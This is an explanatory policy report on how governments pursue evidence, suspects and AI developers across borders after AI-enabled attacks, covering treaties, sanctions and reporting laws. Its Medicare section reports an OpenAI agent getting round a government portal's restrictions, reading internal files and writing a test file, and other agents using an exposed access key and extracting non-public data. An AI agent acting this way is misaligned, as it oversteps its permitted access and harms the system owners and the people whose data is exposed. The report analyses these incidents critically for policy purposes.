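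Under MAIM, a saboteur could reduce the confusion by announcing what it did and why. But it would give up the deniability that makes covert sabotage less provocative, and another state could falsely claim responsibility. Nuclear deterrence has less of this problem because a missile launch is easier to trace than corrupted data.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a different objection. If developers make their projects very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The proposal presents physical attacks as a last resort, but that offers little reassurance if the earlier options stop working. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise says that stability would require each side to be sufficiently able to monitor and sabotage the other's projects. Deterrence would then depend on keeping the most dangerous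 projects vulnerable, and the same weaknesses could let criminals steal the models.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks. They say they are describing incentives that states already have, as Cold War analysts did when writing about nuclear deterrence. This answers the charge of warmongering, but they also recommend ways to make MAIM stable, so critics can fairly ask whether it would be.

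The law on state responsibility gives little support for sabotaging another state's AI project. Training a powerful model doesn't in itself breach an obligation to other states, so sabotage would not qualify as a countermeasure. A plea of necessity would require an imminent danger, which is hard to show while a model is still in training. A treaty limiting such projects could make some non-violent sabotage lawful, but the saboteur would first have to prove that the other state had broken the treaty.

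## What can governments do when evidence and suspects lie in different countries?

In the first days after an attack, a government mostly depends on foreign companies choosing to help. Formal ways of getting evidence from abroad take anywhere from a few days to two years, and some suspects live in countries that will never hand them over. A government has more power over a foreign developer than over a foreign criminal, because the developer usually wants to do business in that government's country.

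### The first hours

The speed of an investigation depends on which countries are involved. In the six-country example, suppose the victim is in France, the rented server in Germany, the host in the United States, the reseller in India and the user in Russia. The developer's location doesn't matter here, because it has no records of the attack.

The French investigators start with the address of the server in Germany. They can report it to the compute provider the same day, and the provider can disconnect the server under its terms of service. The provider should copy the disk first, because the agent's program ran there and the data may be lost when the account is closed. If the investigators also know which host served the model, that host can suspend the reseller's key and search its logs for other victims to warn. None of this requires a court order, but a company can refuse, and disconnecting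 the server alerts the user.

Police can also ask for a freeze on deletion while they prepare a formal request. American providers must keep specified records for 90 days if a US agency asks, and the agency can extend this by another 90. Under the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, a member state that preserves data for another member must keep it for at least 60 days. Members run contact points that are available at any hour. The French would still need permission to read the log, but without a freeze it may be deleted before they get it.

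In an emergency, American law lets a provider give US authorities a customer's messages without a court order if it believes in good faith that someone could otherwise die or suffer serious injury. An AI agent shutting down a hospital would meet this test, but one copying a customer list would not. French police would usually have to make such a request through an American agency. Criminals have abused this procedure. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who sent emergency requests while posing as police.

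### Orders sent directly to a foreign provider

The EU's e-evidence regulation, which by its terms has applied since 18 August 2026, lets a French judge send an order straight to a compute provider in Germany. The provider has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. French authorities must notify German authorities of many orders for sensitive data, and the German authorities can refuse those orders on limited grounds, such as press freedom. A provider that ignores an order risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover. The regulation binds every EU member except Denmark.

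Companies from outside the EU that serve customers there must name someone in the EU to receive these orders, so the judge could also try sending one to the American host. But a service that stores or processes customers' data falls under the regulation only if storage is a defining part of what it offers. A firm that rents out servers clearly meets that condition, but one that sells a model's answers may not.

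American law creates a second difficulty. It generally forbids US providers from giving a foreign government the content of customers' communications unless the two countries have a special agreement. The host could lawfully disclose the name on the reseller's account, but if the judge also demanded the text of the requests, the host might have to break either European or American law. The host could object to the order, and a French court would then decide whether to uphold it.

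The CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, allows such agreements. The UK's took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. Talks with Canada and the EU had not produced one by mid-2025. Under an agreement, British investigators can send an order approved under British law directly to an American provider, without review by an American judge. The order must concern a serious crime, and it can't target Americans or anyone in the United States. The Justice Department told Congress that the UK had sent American providers more than 20,000 orders in the first two years, while US authorities had sent 63 to British providers. If the victim were in London rather than Paris, investigators could probably get the host's logs much sooner.

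The same act requires American providers to obey US orders for data they control, wherever they store it. An American victim's case would therefore be easier still, even if the host kept its logs in Ireland.

### Mutual legal assistance and extradition

When French authorities can't obtain evidence directly, they must request it through mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state gathers evidence for another. A French prosecutor sends a request to the US Justice Department, which checks it and asks an American court for a warrant. The host then responds to the warrant, and the evidence is sent back through the same channels. American judges require probable cause before they let anyone read messages, and foreign prosecutors who are unused to that standard often have to revise their requests.

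In 2014 the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention found that countries normally took six to 24 months to respond to requests for evidence. The European Commission put the average at ten months when it proposed the e-evidence rules. The delays add up, because the host's log identifies only the reseller. If the United States takes ten months to identify the reseller and India takes another ten to identify its customer, the French learn the user's name 20 months after the attack. Until the United States responds, they can't ask the reseller to preserve its records, because they don't know that it exists. If the host voluntarily named the reseller in the first week, the French could make that request before the records were deleted, which might save the case.

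Extradition is slower and less certain. Poland arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian accused of ransomware attacks, in October 2021 and sent him to the United States five months later. Gary McKinnon, a British man accused of hacking US military computers, fought extradition until the UK government blocked it in 2012, ten years after his American indictment. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens, so other countries cannot use extradition against a Russian user who stays in Russia.

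| Step | Typical time | What it could achieve in the example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary action | Hours to days | Disconnect the server, copy its disk and warn other victims | The company can refuse |
| Emergency disclosure | Hours | Give police the host's logs | Usually requires a danger to life |
| Direct order | Ten days within the EU | Obtain the German rental records and disk | Depends on which countries have agreements |
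| Mutual legal assistance | Six to 24 months | Obtain the text of the requests from the US and the customer's name from India | Records may have expired |
| Extradition | Months to a decade | Bring the user to trial | Russia won't extradite its citizens |

### The cybercrime treaties

The Budapest Convention has about 80 parties, including the United States, Japan, Australia and most of Europe. They must make hacking a crime, give their police powers to secure electronic evidence, and help with one another's investigations. Russia, China and India have not joined, so in this example France would have to rely on a separate treaty with India or on India's goodwill.

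A second protocol to the convention, open for signature since 2022, would let investigators in one member state ask a provider in another for a customer's name and contact details. If the provider didn't answer within 30 days, the investigators could turn to the provider's government. The protocol would also speed up help in emergencies. It needs five ratifications to take effect and had not received them by mid-2025.

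The UN Convention against Cybercrime is potentially much broader. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and more than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including Russia and China but not the United States. Signing doesn't bind a state to the treaty's main duties. At the end of 2025, the convention was far short of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect.

Human Rights Watch, EFF and others object that the UN convention goes far beyond hacking. Members would help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government that punishes insults to the president with five years in prison could ask another member for a blogger's account records. The other member may refuse if it believes the purpose is to punish someone's political opinions, but it might not if it wants to please its neighbour, and the treaty leaves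 many of the safeguards to national law. Supporters can rightly reply that existing treaties leave out some of the countries where attackers live, but a state that shelters hackers could probably find grounds to refuse requests under the new treaty too.

Another objection to direct orders is that they get less outside scrutiny. In mutual legal assistance, officials and often a judge in the second country examine the request. Under a CLOUD Act agreement, the provider is usually the only outsider who sees the order, and it may know nothing about the case. The EU keeps a role for the second country but gives it only ten days to object. Faster access would help an official who wanted to identify a journalist's source as much as it would help the French victim.

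### The Medicare portal case

Australia learned of the first publicly known intrusion by an AI agent into a government website from an email that OpenAI sent 84 days later, not through any of these procedures.

On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance programme. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got around the site's restrictions, read internal files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server, without OpenAI or the Australian government noticing.

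OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing billions of past agent runs, a search it began after the Hugging Face attack. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August. OpenAI waited another 30 days before telling Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

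At 2.42am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, at its public mailbox for reporting security flaws. The email, covered in TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*, said that an OpenAI model had found a "security vulnerability" and used it. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, and it offered a briefing.

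The government was slow too. Staff first saw the email on a Friday afternoon, about 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. A phone call from OpenAI to a senior official would probably have avoided most of that delay.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. He had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government started a forensic investigation and set up a task force that would also consider whether to refer the case to the police. Five days later, OpenAI apologised and promised its own Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI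 apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. This was probably the most important admission in the case, since Australia learned of the breach from an email that OpenAI chose to send after searching its own records.

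On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the case, but did not publish the review's findings. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese didn't answer directly when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also states that the agent broke no current law, but no court has considered that question. No prosecution appears to have followed.

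### What could Australia have compelled?

Australia's CLOUD Act agreement would have been useful if a customer in another country had run the agent from an OpenAI account. It is poorly suited to a case where OpenAI is the suspect, because Australian orders can't target American companies. The offence may also not have been serious enough, because the agreement covers crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data has a maximum of two. More serious charges generally require proof of damage or of a plan to commit another crime.

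Mutual legal assistance was more likely to work, because an American court could have ordered OpenAI to produce its transcripts. But Australian police would first have had to open a criminal case, and the basic Australian offence, like its American and British counterparts, requires intent. Prosecutors can sometimes prove a company's intent by showing that its corporate culture tolerated the crime, but probably only if an employee or other representative committed the act.

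Australia's parliament can summon witnesses, but a summons is hard to enforce against an executive who stays in California. A court could order an OpenAI office in Australia to hand over records, but the parent company probably controlled them.

Australia's forensic investigators could examine the government's servers, but only OpenAI could search its own runs for visits that nobody in Australia had noticed. The government therefore depended heavily on what OpenAI told it. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agents' contact with three other Australian websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had used an exposed access key to retrieve configuration information and survey statistics from a Victorian health system. It then added that another agent had extracted details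 of a New South Wales wildfire database that were not meant to be public.

### Reaching developers through their markets

A regulator that can make cooperation a condition of doing business doesn't need a foreign court's help. Australia plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would do this. Its duties would apply to all frontier developers "that wish to operate in Australia", according to a ministerial statement quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. Developers would have to manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models and disclose incidents quickly. A new regulator could penalise those that didn't.

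The EU already has such powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer outside the EU usually has to appoint a representative there, so the Commission has someone to send its demands to.

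The Commission can use these powers without a suspect, a criminal charge or proof of intent. But it can't search an office in San Francisco, so a developer that would rather pay a fine or leave the EU market can still withhold its records. The rules apply to models that developers place on the EU market, so an internal prototype, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, may fall outside them. If a company sells a related model in the EU, the Commission could still ask what the incident revealed about that model.

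Control over market access gives small countries less influence than large ones. The EU has about 450 million people and Australia about 28 million, so a developer could more easily delay its products in Australia than in Europe. Australians would then lose a useful service while foreign agents could still reach their websites. Australia could reduce this risk by copying rules that developers already follow elsewhere.

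Australia is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. According to Information Age, it would apply if a company's model "engages in harmful conduct" and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone ordered the intrusion, which would remove the main obstacle in the Medicare case. Prosecutors would still need the company's internal records to show what steps it had taken.

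### Duties to report incidents

The EU, California and New York have each passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents.

| Place | In force | Deadline | Who receives the report | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Enforceable since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets two to 15 days, depending on the harm | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents, such as deaths, grave disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property |
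| California | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Mainly catastrophic harm, injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| New York | January 2027 | 72 hours | A state office | Broadly similar incidents |

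OpenAI's 30-day delay would have exceeded all of these deadlines. But the Medicare breach probably wouldn't have been reportable under any of the three laws, since it injured nobody and did little damage. The laws also send reports to the developer's regulator, not to the victim, so a Californian official could have received a prompt report about the breach without the Australian government hearing of it.

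Australia's review recommends that the government consider time limits for reporting "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). This approach suits agents better because it doesn't depend on how much damage an agent did. Developers could object that they need time to check the facts and that trivial reports will overwhelm officials. Requiring developers to send a short warning within days of finding evidence of an intrusion, and a full account later, would answer much of the first objection. OpenAI has since said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. To address the second objection, the law could limit the duty to cases in which an agent entered someone else's system without permission.

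Deadlines that start when the developer discovers an incident leave another gap, because a company that rarely checks for incidents will find few to report. OpenAI took 54 days to discover the Medicare breach. A reporting law must therefore also require developers to keep and review their agents' records. Otherwise, careful developers will report more incidents than careless ones and look worse. HeadTopics reports that Australia expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report on time, which would also encourage them to check for incidents.

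### Sanctions, indictments and seizures

Governments can act against attackers they will never arrest. An indictment sets out the accusation, often with evidence, and puts the accused at risk of arrest in any country that would extradite them. Sanctions freeze any assets the person has in the country imposing them and prohibit its citizens and companies from dealing with that person. Police can also seize servers in a friendly country even if the people who control them live elsewhere.

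The campaign against LockBit, a ransomware group, combined all three. In February 2024, British, American and other police forces seized 34 servers and took over the group's website. In May, US prosecutors indicted Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian they identified as LockBit's leader, and the United States, the UK and Australia put sanctions on him. LockBit had a new site running within a week of the seizure, but Britain's National Crime Agency said in May that the group's monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73%. That figure comes from the agency that led the operation, and some of LockBit's partners may have moved to other groups.

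LockBit was unusually vulnerable to exposure because it was a business. Its partners had to trust it with their money and identities, and its victims had to be willing to pay. Once a group's leader is under sanctions, a victim that pays the ransom may break the law. Publicity also unsettled the sellers of stolen model access in the Storm-2139 case. It would have less effect on an intelligence officer, who has a salary, has no customers and probably doesn't plan to travel to the United States, where they could be arrested.

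Seizing the server is probably the most useful of the three measures against AI-enabled attacks. The machine that ran an agent may hold its instructions and transcripts, so the police may learn whether anyone ordered the attack even if they never catch the user. But an agent running on open weights can start again on another machine.

Governments can also punish companies that knowingly rent machines to criminals. In February 2025, the same three countries sanctioned Zservers, a Russian firm that had supplied servers to LockBit's partners, and Dutch police took 127 of its servers offline. These actions affected many attackers at once. It would be unfair to treat a provider like Modal the same way, since on the public evidence it didn't know about the attack.

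Sanctions require much less proof than a conviction, so governments can use them when no trial is possible, but mistakes are also more likely. A person named in error might lose access to their bank account and have to challenge secret evidence.

Export restrictions limit what a whole country can do and don't punish anyone for a particular attack. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in other countries' data centres. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence unless the company receiving them has its headquarters in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China has threatened to retaliate. The rules could slow the training of large models and make it more expensive for a state to run thousands of agents, but they won't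 stop one person with a gaming card and an open-weight model.

### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have begun to set up a way to warn each other about AI incidents. After a summit on 25 September 2026, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's foreign ministry described the outcome similarly.

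Such a channel could be most useful when an agent has attacked something without anyone ordering it. Suppose an American developer's agent breaks into a Chinese power company during a test. Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from the United States and might suspect an intelligence agency. The US government could use the channel to say that a company had caused it by accident, tell the Chinese which addresses to block, and promise to stop the test. A government that had ordered the attack could give the same explanation, so China would have no particular reason to believe it without evidence. The Americans might also have to share some of the agent's logs.

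Progress since September has been slow. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is separate from incident reporting. Neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working.

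The United States and China also haven't published a definition of an incident or said who will answer a call. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country is a likely trigger. The Medicare breach would have met Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

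In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo also told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. If OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese government website in June instead of an Australian one, American officials might not have known until at least August. By then, Chinese investigators could have found the intrusion themselves and spent weeks deciding whom to blame.
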